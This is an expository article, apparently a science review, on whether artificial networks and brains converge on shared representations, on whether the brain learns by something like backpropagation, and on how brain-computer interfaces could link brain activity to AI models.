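A network's width, the number of units in a layer, can distort similarity scores even when the method fits no weights. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the similarity score CKA is above zero even for two unrelated sets of random numbers. More units allow more accidental matches, so this false similarity grows with the number of units relative to the number of stimuli, and a wider network can score higher whatever it is compared with.

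Deeper networks can also appear more similar by chance. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 60-layer networks give 3,600, and the highest of 3,600 chance results will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the data. They randomly reassign the captions to the pictures, which destroys any real relationship, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5 percent of the time. They then rescale the real score s:

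corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

Suppose a small network scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. Their corrected scores are 0.14 and 0.09, so the small network scores higher after correction.

The researchers applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and similarity no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. The correction makes little difference to that measure because its chance level depends on the numbers of neighbours and stimuli, not on the width of the network. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 stimuli, the chance score is only about 0.01.

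Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks are converging on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Network A in the toy case is similar to the brain in this way. The Aristotelian claim is weaker than the Platonic one, since two systems with identical distances must also have identical neighbours.

Their study matters for studies that use brain recordings, although it included none itself. Shen and colleagues used CKA with language models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. Larger models are generally wider and deeper and also do better on the tests, so some of the correlation of 0.89 could come from size. The effect of width should be smaller with thousands of photographs than with 1,024. Shuffling the photographs relative to the brain responses and repeating the comparison would show how much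 of the correlation is real.

### Is the shared structure local, global or merely coarse?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a reply to Gröger and colleagues, questions whether only neighbourhoods survive the correction. It points out that Gröger and colleagues compared shared neighbours, a local measure that ignores distances, with CKA, a global measure that depends on them. The poor result for CKA might therefore be due to the distances and not to the wider scale.

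To separate the two, You et al. used a global measure that ignores distances. If each picture is a town, the measure relies on the set of roads that connects all the towns with the shortest total length. For 1,024 towns, this takes 1,023 roads. You et al. found one set of roads for the vision model and another for the language model, then counted how many pairs of towns had a direct road in both. In the toy case, the brain's roads run from cat to dog, dog to car and car to lorry. Network A shares two of these three roads, because it connects its animals to its vehicles through the cat and the lorry. Network B shares all three.

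All 204 pairs of models shared more roads than expected by chance, after correction, and the overlap generally increased as the models grew. When the researchers also required the roads to have similar lengths, the agreement fell sharply. At a setting where a length difference of about 7 percent halves the credit for a shared road, the models kept only 35 percent of their global score and 39 percent of their local score. Stricter settings necessarily lower the scores, but that does not as easily explain why they also weakened the tendency for more capable models to agree more.

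You et al. have shown that some structure beyond separate neighbourhoods survives. But their global measure may not differ much from the local one, since the shortest road network consists mostly of links between close neighbours. Across the 204 pairs, the two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. The study's most useful finding is that the disagreement is mainly about distances, at both the local and global scales.

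The word "local" can also mislead. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that with only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours make up the nearest 1 percent of the collection. Two models can then agree that a bus is a neighbour of a red sports car simply because the collection contains no other sports car.

Koepke and colleagues tested this by adding more pictures and captions. With 1,024 items, a vision model and a language model shared 13.5 percent of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million items, they shared 0.8 percent, or about one neighbour for every 12 pictures. That is very little agreement, though still far above chance. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data stayed about as similar as before, so the larger collection alone does not explain the drop.

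An example from Koepke and colleagues suggests why agreement falls in a larger collection. Given enough pictures, a vision model may match a car to another photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car from any angle. Agreement held up when the researchers compared the nearest 1 percent of the larger collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours. Vision and language models thus share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. The researchers also found that the original trend towards greater agreement levelled off in recent language models.

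Brain studies are open to the same objection. Time in a scanner is limited, so even the largest experiments use thousands of pictures, not millions. Even if each picture in a set that small has the same nearest neighbours in a network as in a brain, the two may share little more than coarse distinctions, such as that a giraffe is more like a zebra than a kitchen.

### The Umwelt hypothesis

Some researchers doubt that there is a single best representation to converge on. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) propose that two systems will have similar representations only as far as their inputs, goals and physical limits overlap. "Umwelt" is a biological term for the world as a particular species perceives it. A bee, for example, can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't, but it cannot see red. Its representation of a flower suits its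 own senses and needs, rather than being a poor attempt at the human one.

If all good systems approach one representation, as one hypothesis holds, any difference between them should be an error that shrinks as they improve. The other hypothesis, that each system suits its own circumstances, implies that some differences should be systematic and lasting. Bosch and colleagues point to differences between species and between people. For instance, someone who learns to read develops a brain region that responds to written words.

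Networks also differ from people in systematic ways. Most conventionally trained vision networks rely heavily on texture to recognise objects, whereas people rely more on shape. Such a network may classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Bosch and colleagues add that networks rarely predict one person's brain activity as well as other people's does. The networks therefore lack some of what people have in common.

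This is good evidence against the strongest form of the Platonic hypothesis, but supporters can reply that today's networks are still too limited to have converged. The Umwelt hypothesis also risks fitting any result, because its supporters can attribute similarities between two systems to overlapping circumstances and differences to circumstances that don't overlap. To make a testable prediction, they would have to say in advance which changes to a network's training will bring it closer to the brain and by how much. Bosch and colleagues recommend research of this kind, which would map how similarity depends on each constraint.

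The two views are hard to test on current AI systems, because developers train them on photographs that people took and text that people wrote, and both hypotheses predict that such systems will resemble people to some extent. A capable network trained only on sonar or magnetic field data would be a better test. If it came to represent objects as people do, that would favour the Platonic hypothesis.

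Two systems can also have similar patterns without representing the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses the example of a brain state that usually occurs when someone sees a dog but sometimes occurs when she sees a horse in poor light. Correlation alone cannot show whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents "a dog or a badly lit horse" and is always right. To find out, researchers would have to study how the rest of the system uses the state. A high similarity score shows that two systems organise the same stimuli in similar ways, but not what either system represents those stimuli as.

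### Networks trained on brain recordings

*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 networks trained on EEG recordings from the scalp. If such networks recover real structure from the brain, the better ones should resemble one another. They might also resemble vision and language models that process what the person was watching during the recording.

The EEG recordings came from six people who watched three hours of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. The researchers rated each network by how well they could recover standard EEG features, such as the strength of different brain rhythms, from its internal activity. Networks with higher ratings were more similar to networks of other designs, as measured by both shared neighbours and CKA. A network's size did not consistently predict its rating.

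To correct for chance, Waehner and colleagues shifted one recording in time against the other, which breaks the real match but keeps the slow changes in each signal. Shuffling the data would not have been enough, because each moment of a television programme or an EEG recording resembles the next, and any two slowly changing signals can appear related. In one family of networks, raw similarity to a vision model rose with network size, but so did the similarity of the shifted recordings. Once the researchers subtracted this baseline, similarity no longer rose consistently with size.

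Networks with higher ratings were also more similar to language models when similarity was measured by CKA, but not consistently when it was measured by shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues found nearly the reverse for vision and language. Waehner and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that simple sensory features may determine which moments of EEG are close neighbours, while broader patterns carry some of the meaning of a scene.

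The study is too small to overturn the earlier results. The researchers note that it used six participants and a single data set, and that similarity to vision and language models exceeded the time-shifted baseline only modestly. The EEG networks may also have converged simply because any two networks that accurately encode the same brain rhythms will resemble each other to some extent. Waehner and colleagues have shown that different networks can find similar structure in brain recordings, but not that a network trained on text or pictures comes to encode a scene as a viewer's brain does.

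### How a network compares with another person's brain

The similarity between two people's brain representations is a useful benchmark for all these results. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) measured it using fMRI recordings of eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, most of which the others did not see. For each person, the researchers trained a program to convert brain activity into a list of numbers that stayed nearly the same whenever that person saw the same photograph again. These numbers gave each photograph's position in a space specific to that person.

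The researchers then tried to line up these spaces without giving the computer any information about which points belonged together. This is like turning one unlabelled map of a country until its towns line up with those on another. The computer could rotate or reflect a space but not stretch it, so the distances between points stayed the same.

They tested the alignment on 515 photographs that everyone had seen but that had not been used to create it. Given one person's response to a photograph, the computer identified another person's response to the same photograph 82 percent of the time, compared with about 0.2 percent for guessing. Different people's spaces must therefore share much of their layout, at least for visual scenes.

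The study then compared the same brains with four artificial networks. This time the computer had the advantage of knowing which brain response went with which photograph:

| Comparison | Correct photograph ranked first |
|---|---|
| One person to another, no matched examples | 82% |
| Best network to a person, nearly rigid alignment | 29% |
| Best network to a person, flexible linear prediction | 51% |
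| Text-only network to a person, flexible linear prediction | 11% |

Flexible prediction did much better than rigid alignment, which suggests that the vision networks contain much of the information in the brain responses but arrange it differently. Similarly, You and colleagues found that among artificial networks, distances matched less well than the pattern of connections.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks. The researchers designed the brain spaces to identify individual photographs reliably, and using the same design for all eight people may have made those spaces more alike. They used only the final layer of each network, although middle layers often match the brain better, and the networks were far from the largest available. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also caution that picking out the right photograph does not directly prove that the distances between photographs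 are the same. The gap between 82 and 51 percent therefore does not measure how far AI in general is from the human brain. But the result does undermine one reading of the study's title, because the "universal" geometry is common to eight human brains with similar anatomy and similar surroundings growing up, and none of the four networks tested fitted it nearly as well.

Brains and networks most clearly share information about broad categories. Linear prediction detects this shared information in both vision and language, although careless methods have exaggerated how much there is. Vision and language models have also converged on which things they represent as near each other, and this result holds after correcting for network size, though only at a coarse level. There is no comparable evidence that networks and brains are converging on the same distances between things.

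It is less certain that further progress in AI will bring networks closer to brains. The best evidence that it will is the correlation of 0.89 for language models, but that comes from a measure that can rise with network size. For vision, the match to individual neurons has stopped improving or even declined while networks have kept getting better at recognising objects. There is therefore good reason to doubt that capable AI will end up encoding the world just as people do. But the resemblance is real enough that a network that has never been connected to a brain can help a computer identify, about half the time, which of 515 photographs a person was looking at.

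## Do brains and artificial networks learn in the same way?

Nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses. It almost certainly doesn't run backpropagation exactly as a computer does, but it may do something with a similar effect, and recent experiments in mice support part of that idea. The differences in the results of learning are clearer. Children learn to talk from far fewer words than a leading language model needs, and people keep learning all their lives without losing most of what they know.

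### One step of backpropagation

A brain or artificial network that learns from its mistakes has to work out which of its many connections caused them. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Whittington and Bogacz, in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, give the example of a child who says the wrong name for a letter. The error may arise in visual areas of the brain, in speech areas or somewhere between them, and learning has to change the right connections in each.

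Backpropagation solves this problem with arithmetic. Take a network with one input x, two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output y:

h1 = w1 × x

h2 = w2 × x

y = v1 × h1 + v2 × h2

Suppose x = 1, w1 = 1, w2 = 0.5, v1 = 2 and v2 = −1. The hidden activities are then 1 and 0.5, and the output is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the right answer is 2.5, the output's error is +1, meaning the output should have been higher.

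The algorithm now works backwards. It multiplies the output's error by the weight that connects each hidden unit to the output, which gives errors of +2 for h1 and −1 for h2. The second error is negative because h2 pulls the output down, so it should have been less active. Every weight then changes by the same rule:

change = learning rate × activity of the sending unit × error of the receiving unit

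With a learning rate of 0.1, the update looks like this:

| Weight | Sender's activity | Receiver's error | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 1 | +1 | +0.10 | 2.10 |
| v2 | 0.5 | +1 | +0.05 | −0.95 |
| w1 | 1 | +2 | +0.20 | 1.20 |
| w2 | 1 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.40 |

The new output is 2.10 × 1.20 − 0.95 × 0.40 = 2.14, so one step has cut the error from 1 to 0.36. In real networks, hidden units apply a nonlinear function to their totals, so the algorithm also multiplies each hidden error by that function's slope. Otherwise the procedure is the same for billions of weights. Together, the weight changes follow the gradient, the direction in which the error falls most steeply.

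### What a neuron would have to know

In the example, w2 changed in the right direction only because the algorithm used the value of v2, a connection farther along. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, doesn't receive such information. Whittington and Bogacz explain that it changes strength in response to local signals, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins. In a conventional artificial network, separate software calculates the errors, and the brain has no equivalent.

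The brain could send errors back through feedback connections, which are common in the cortex. But those connections would need the same strengths as the forward ones (2 and −1 in the example), even as the forward ones changed. Neurons in the cortex connect in both directions more often than chance would predict, but not always, and no obvious mechanism keeps the two strengths equal.

Timing is another difficulty. A computer finishes the forward calculation, stores every unit's activity and then runs the backward pass. A brain keeps receiving sights and sounds while it learns, so error signals sent through the same neurons could get mixed up with sensory signals. The errors also need the right sign and size for each neuron, yet a neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes. It could signal a negative error by firing less than usual, but many cortical neurons already fire so rarely that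 their rate can't fall much.

A simpler scheme would broadcast one signal to the whole brain, as the chemical dopamine may do when a reward is better than expected. The signal would indicate whether things had gone well or badly, but not whether a particular synapse had helped. According to Whittington and Bogacz, models that learn this way are slow and scale poorly to larger networks. *Diffusion of neuromodulators for temporal credit assignment* (Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated compromise in which error information spreads through the nearby network like a diffusing chemical. Neurons without direct feedback could use the local concentration, which improved learning on three tasks.

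These difficulties count against exact backpropagation, but *Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) argues that the brain may approximate it. The paper proposes that feedback connections change neurons' activity, and that these changes give each synapse roughly the same learning signal as backpropagation would. It also argues that, because following a gradient works so well in artificial networks, evolution "would favour getting as close as possible to computing the gradients" (quoted in Yuan, 2020, *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation, Offers Insights for Understanding Learning*). That is a reason to look for such a mechanism, but evolution often produces what works well enough with the parts available.

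Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in the 1980s and co-wrote the 2020 paper, later leaned towards a different view, suggesting in 2023 that artificial networks may have a better learning algorithm than the brain. His reason was that GPT-4 held far more factual knowledge than any person, though it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain.

### Feedback through random connections

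Whittington and Bogacz report that networks can still learn to classify images well when errors travel back through fixed random connections, so feedback connections do not need to copy the forward weights exactly.

The small network above can still improve when the feedback strengths 2 and −1 are replaced with two arbitrary numbers, 0.5 and 0.3. The hidden errors become +0.5 and +0.3, so w1 rises to 1.05 and w2 rises to 0.53, which is the wrong direction for w2. The output weights change as before, and the new output is 2.10 × 1.05 − 0.95 × 0.53 = 1.70. The error falls from 1 to 0.80, a smaller drop than with backpropagation. Over many examples in a larger network, the forward weights tend to adjust to the random feedback until the hidden errors it produces push the weights in roughly the right direction.

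Random feedback does worse on harder problems. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that it performed far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. Learned feedback weights may work better. *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* describes a rule that uses spikes to align feedback weights with forward ones. In a simulated cortical circuit trained to imitate another network, the rule beat random feedback and did about as well as copying the forward weights. No experiment has yet shown that real synapses follow such a rule.

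### Settling before learning

According to the theory of predictive coding, each level of the cortex constantly predicts the activity of another level, and some neurons signal the errors in those predictions. The errors are then part of the network's ordinary activity, so no outside program has to calculate them.

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that such networks learn by a distinct principle, which they call prospective configuration. The network receives both the input and the right answer. Its hidden neurons then shift their activity until the total mismatch, or energy, is as small as possible. The weights change only after that, in a way that makes the new pattern of activity more likely next time. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the activity changes as a result.

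Song and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Next time, it should expect less sound but just as much smell.

To put numbers on this, let the river activate one hidden neuron h, let that neuron predict both the sound and the smell, and set all three connections to 1. The bear predicts 1 for both and observes 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. Backpropagation gives h an error of −1 and weakens the connection from the river to h. Because the smell depends on the same connection, the bear now also expects less salmon. With prospective configuration, h first settles at the value that minimises

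E = (h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²

The three terms are the mismatches for h, the sound and the smell, and the minimum is at h = 2/3. At that level, h would predict too little smell, so the connection from h to the smell receives a positive error and grows. This compensates for the weaker connection from the river.

| After one update | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 1 |
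| Backpropagation (learning rate 0.1) | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Prospective configuration (learning rate 0.3) | 0.78 | 0.96 |

The learning rates differ so that both rules lower the expected sound by about the same amount. Prospective configuration does less than half as much damage to the correct expectation.

In simulations by Song and colleagues, this advantage carried over to larger networks. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rule, which makes the comparison fairer. Prospective configuration learned faster in a network with 15 layers, and it did particularly well when the weights changed after every example, as they presumably do in an animal. It also did better with little data and with categories whose meaning kept changing. But the tasks were small by the standards of modern AI, such as recognising clothing in tiny pictures. Letting the neurons settle also takes a lot of computing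 on ordinary chips.

Song and colleagues also used their theory to explain an earlier experiment on people. Participants moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it one way if the background was blue and the other way if it was red. After a session with no force, the experimenters paired the red background with the force that had gone with blue. This changed how people later moved when the background was blue, although they had seen only red while feeling that force again. In a network with prospective configuration, the familiar force partly reactivates the hidden neuron that represents the blue background, so its connections can change. Under backpropagation, that neuron stays inactive, so its connections don't change.

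This is suggestive, but the comparison was with a minimal network trained with plain backpropagation. A larger network with a memory for recent events might also infer the context. The two learning rules are also closely related. Song and colleagues note that changing the weights during the first few steps of settling gives the same result as backpropagation. Evidence for predictive coding in the cortex would therefore not rule out something like backpropagation.

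### Teaching signals in dendrites

Another group of theories relies on the shape of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. These cells receive input through branches called dendrites. The basal dendrites, near the cell body, mostly receive signals on their way up from the senses. The apical dendrite extends towards the surface of the brain and ends in a tuft, which receives much of the feedback from other areas. If teaching signals arrive at the tuft while sensory signals arrive near the cell body, the neuron can keep the two separate without needing a distinct backward phase.

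*Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) proposes that feedback to a neuron's dendrites controls when it fires in rapid bursts, and that these bursts direct changes in its synapses. Inhibitory neurons regulate how much feedback gets through. Simulated networks with this mechanism learned to recognise complex images.

In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) doubt that dendrites can calculate the errors by themselves. In their simulations, models of that kind failed to learn across more than two brain areas in a row. Such models also need inhibitory neurons that exactly copy the activity of their neighbours, which is unlikely. Max and colleagues instead give each area two populations of pyramidal neurons, one for representations and one for errors, with connections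 based on the visual cortex of macaques. In their model, signals flow continuously in both directions and learning never pauses. Although they are promoting a rival model, learning across more than two areas is a real test, because the cortex has many more.

### What happens in a learning mouse

To look for teaching signals, researchers need to know which neurons should become more active, and nobody knows this for natural skills. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by deciding themselves how particular neurons would affect a task. In each of six mice, they chose eight or ten neurons and randomly divided them into two equal groups. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. When the pattern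 reached the target angle, the mouse got sugar water.

The mice improved over two weeks, while a microscope recorded calcium signals from near each neuron's cell body and from farther up its apical dendrite. The two signals usually rose together, so the researchers measured whether the dendrite's signal was stronger or weaker than expected from the cell body's. When the pattern was moving towards the target, the extra dendritic signal was relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the unhelpful ones. When the pattern was moving away, this reversed. All six mice showed the effect. A single broadcast signal could not have produced this effect, because the signal would have affected both groups in the same way.

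When the team then activated inhibitory neurons that act on the apical dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and learning worsened. Mark Harnett, who led the research, told MIT that this was the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. Nature published the study in February 2026.

The signals were faint: a computer using the dendrites' activity before a trial ended could distinguish successful trials from unsuccessful ones only 57 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The signals also tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas textbook backpropagation uses the error itself. The inhibition also made the neurons less active, so it may have disrupted learning in some other way. Most importantly, the chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, like the output unit in the worked example, whereas the hard part of backpropagation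 is finding the right error for neurons several steps further back. Some neurons that did not control the screen showed similar signals if their activity was correlated with that of neurons that did, but the experiment did not establish where the signals came from.

A dendritic signal might also help the animal act rather than learn. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* describes mice that learned to lick towards a spout. After a miss, a mouse sometimes tried again and sometimes gave up, and its tuft dendrites showed distinct activity when it corrected itself. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet separated teaching signals from moment-to-moment computation.

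Other experiments show that learning affects some parts of a neuron more than others. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) trained mice to fear a sound. Afterwards, the tuft dendrites of neurons in the auditory cortex responded more strongly to the sound, but their basal dendrites did not.

Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, watched individual synapses while mice learned. Apical synapses tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as their neighbours on the branch, and basal synapses if they were active when the whole neuron fired. When the researchers blocked the neuron's firing, basal synapses strengthened less and apical ones were unaffected. A single neuron therefore used at least two learning rules at once,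 whereas an artificial network typically uses the same rule for all its weights, according to UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*.

That result counts against a literal version of backpropagation in every synapse. It is less of a problem for Lillicrap and colleagues, because a pair of local rules could still push the network roughly along the gradient, though nobody has measured whether they do. The experiments so far favour learning that is more precise than a single broadcast reward would allow, but they don't show how closely it resembles backpropagation.

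### How many words a child needs

By the age of 13, a child has heard at most about 100 million words, and many children hear far fewer. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a language model released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 27 trillion words, or about 270,000 times as many as a child who hears 100 million.

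This comparison does not show how many words a network needs to learn one language, because such models also learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, tests how much a network can learn from roughly as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. On the competition's tests, the best entries in the first year outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86 percent of the time, close to the 89 percent that individual people manage. These results contradict the older claim that networks need billions of words to learn grammar.

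GPT-BERT did much worse on a test of basic world knowledge, scoring under 60 percent when guessing would give 50. BabyLM's winners have also tended to train on the same text many times, sometimes hundreds, while a child hears most sentences once. The organisers found that entries that used more computing power generally did better, and for 2025 they limited training to ten passes through the text.

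Children also take in much more than words. By the lower estimate, one optic nerve carries 10 million bits per second. At that rate, a child's eye sends the brain about 70 terabytes in the 16,000 hours it is open by the age of four, which is about half the size of 36 trillion tokens. Most of the visual data is repetitive, though, and children born blind still learn to speak well, so vision cannot be the whole explanation.

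In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one toddler's head, with transcripts of what people said nearby. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the right picture about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A network trained with backpropagation can evidently learn some word meanings from a small part of a child's experience. But no such network has yet learned to talk like a four-year-old from only as much experience as a four-year-old has had.

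### Learning from one example

Song and colleagues repeat the standard claim that backpropagation needs many more exposures than a brain does. This fairly describes how weights change during training, but trained language models can also learn without changing their weights. A user can define an invented word in a message, and the model will use it correctly in the next sentence. The new information affects only the model's activity while the conversation lasts. OpenAI demonstrated this kind of learning with GPT-3 in 2020, and later models can pick up a whole set of rules from a long document.

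A single event can cause a lasting change in the brain. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes a form of learning in the hippocampus in which one long electrical surge in a neuron's dendrites strengthens the inputs active within a few seconds before or after it. This may be how an animal remembers a place after one visit. Backpropagation could also store a fact in one large step, but that step would disturb other knowledge that depends on the same weights.

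### Learning without erasing

A network that learns a new task often loses its ability to do the old one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Song and colleagues trained networks alternately on two sets of five kinds of clothing. Prospective configuration preserved more of the earlier learning than backpropagation did, but it didn't eliminate forgetting.

People and artificial networks respond differently to the order of lessons. In 2018 Timo Flesch and colleagues taught volunteers to classify pictures of trees by two different rules. The volunteers did better when they practised one rule at a time than when the two were mixed. A standard network did better with mixed practice, because practising the second rule on its own erased what it had learned about the first.

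One explanation is that the brain has two memory systems. The hippocampus stores new events quickly and replays them later, partly during sleep, so that the cortex can absorb them slowly among older memories. AI developers do something similar when they mix old training data with new. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues updated language models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, and the models did about as well as ones retrained from scratch on all the data. A company that has kept its data can therefore manage forgetting. Most chatbots still don't change their weights as they talk to people. They rely on the current conversation and on stored notes, which can hold facts for months, but this differs from practising a skill until it becomes automatic.

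### Innate drives

A learning rule needs an objective. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct. Infants are born with hunger, pain, curiosity and an interest in people. Newborns turn towards face-like patterns within hours of birth, so their drives also influence what they learn from. A baby who repeatedly drops a spoon is choosing her own training data, which a model learning from a fixed collection of text cannot do.

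Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that much animal behaviour is innate, a product of evolution rather than learning. On this view, comparing a child with an untrained network is misleading, because hundreds of millions of years of selection have already shaped the child's brain. But the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify some 100 trillion synapses. It can supply a good layout, drives and learning rules, but a child must still learn the words of English or any other language.

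Those who think the differences are deep can point to the brain's combination of drives, a body, fast memory and lifelong change. Their opponents can reply that none of these is evidence against the brain using something like backpropagation. Engineers already give networks rewards, replay and external memory, and they train almost all of these networks with backpropagation. A child's advantage could come from her drives or the layout of her brain even if her synapses approximately followed a gradient.

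### Similar results from different rules

In vision, different learning procedures can lead to the same representation. Many neurons in the first visual area of the cortex respond to edges at a particular angle. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field got similar edge detectors from a program designed only to describe patches of natural photographs with as few active units as possible. Networks that learn to name objects by backpropagation also develop edge detectors in their first layer. The photographs are full of edges, so edge detectors are useful to any system that has to describe them efficiently, however it learns.

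Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, generalise this argument. A system that recognises cows by the grass around them will need an exception for a cow on a beach, another for a cow in a barn, and so on. A system that represents the cow's shape avoids this growing list of exceptions. They conclude that any learner with limited resources and a changing environment will tend towards features that stay reliable, even if brains and networks learn those features in very different ways. The paper is theoretical and does not compare learning rules by experiment, but it shows why the similarities in the previous section are weak evidence about how the brain learns.

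Networks that learn in the same way can also end up different. In 2020 Johannes Mehrer and colleagues trained networks with the same design, pictures and learning rule, changing only the random starting weights. The networks recognised objects about equally well, but their internal representations differed considerably. A mismatch between a brain's representations and a network's therefore does not prove that they learn differently.

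How a brain or network changes during learning may reveal more about how it learns than its final state does. In 2020, Aran Nayebi and colleagues trained over a thousand artificial networks with several learning rules, including backpropagation and versions of random feedback. A program could usually identify the rule from how the units' activity changed during training. Using this method on a brain would require recording the same large group of neurons throughout weeks of learning. Francioni's team has recorded a few hundred neurons this way in mice, using a microscope above a window in the skull.

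## Would a working interface need brains and networks to be alike?

A useful interface does not need brains and artificial networks to be alike. It needs brain activity that varies reliably with what the user wants, and a way to learn how the two are related. Likeness becomes important when engineers have no examples of what the activity means. How much the doubt about convergence matters therefore depends on the design:

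- A decoder turns brain activity into text or commands that any computer can use.
- A translator converts brain activity into an AI model's internal representations, so the user's thoughts do not have to pass through text.
- In joint learning, the brain and the machine adapt to each other until they work as one system.

### Decoders learn from examples

A decoder learns from brain recordings paired with what the person was trying to do, and one person can supply all the pairs. After its first half-hour of training, Card and colleagues' speech implant needed another 1.4 hours to reach a vocabulary of 125,000 words, according to the data release for their 2024 study. The data release for *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* contains 12,100 sentences, also from a single participant.

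Some algebra shows why the decoder does not have to resemble the brain. Suppose that v = Wr is a good decoder for a list of firing rates r. Now suppose that another brain mixes the same signals differently, so the electrodes record Ar, where A is any mixing that can be undone. The decoder WA⁻¹ then gives exactly the same output:

WA⁻¹ × Ar = Wr

The mixing may stretch some distances between brain states and shrink others, until their arrangement resembles nothing in an artificial network. With enough pairs, engineers can still find the new weights. Mixing does harm only if it shrinks a useful signal so much that noise hides it and the information is lost.

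Sensors outside the skull lose a lot of information. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes a system that used magnetic brain scans to reconstruct sentences that healthy volunteers were typing from memory. It got 29 percent of the characters wrong on average. For a system called Brain2Qwerty v2, Meta collected about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, who each spent ten hours typing in such a scanner. These decoders also learn from brain recordings paired with text. They use similar AI to speech implants, so they are probably less accurate because they receive a blurrier signal.

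### Translating into a model's own format

A language model represents a word, sentence or picture as a list of numbers called an embedding. A translator would turn brain activity directly into embeddings, which might preserve some of what the architect imagining a staircase cannot put into words.

Jassim, Bosch and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI*, built a translator for visual scenes. They used recordings from four people who had viewed thousands of photographs, up to three times each, and trained a separate network for each person on brain data alone. Each network received the response to a photograph with some patches of cortex hidden, and had to predict how those patches would be represented during another viewing of the same photograph. Scanner noise differs between viewings, so only activity related to the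 photograph could help.

The researchers froze this network and trained a small add-on to convert its output into the input format of Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They then adjusted the language model slightly. The combined system described what a person had seen about as well as a comparable system whose brain network had learned from text from the start.

The researchers connected Llama to the brain using pairs of brain responses and answers to questions about the photographs. Llama had not come to resemble a brain on its own. *MindAlign* (2026) reports a similar approach, which matched fMRI recordings from five people to a language model's embeddings and generated text from imagined speech. If brains and networks were more alike, the connection could be simpler and need fewer examples, but a flexible connection can join formats that differ considerably.

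### Matching two spaces without pairs

Engineers could do without paired examples if the brain and the model arranged things in the same way. Suppose that a person has three thoughts, A, B and C, and a model has three embeddings, P, Q and R. Nobody knows which belongs with which, but engineers can measure the distances within each set:

| Thoughts | Distance | Embeddings | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
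| A to B | 3 | Q to R | 3 |
| B to C | 4 | P to R | 4 |
| A to C | 5 | P to Q | 5 |

The two shorter sides meet at B in one triangle and at R in the other, so B matches R. By the same reasoning, A matches Q and C matches P. If all the distances were equal, every assignment would fit equally well, so the method works only if the arrangement is irregular as well as shared.

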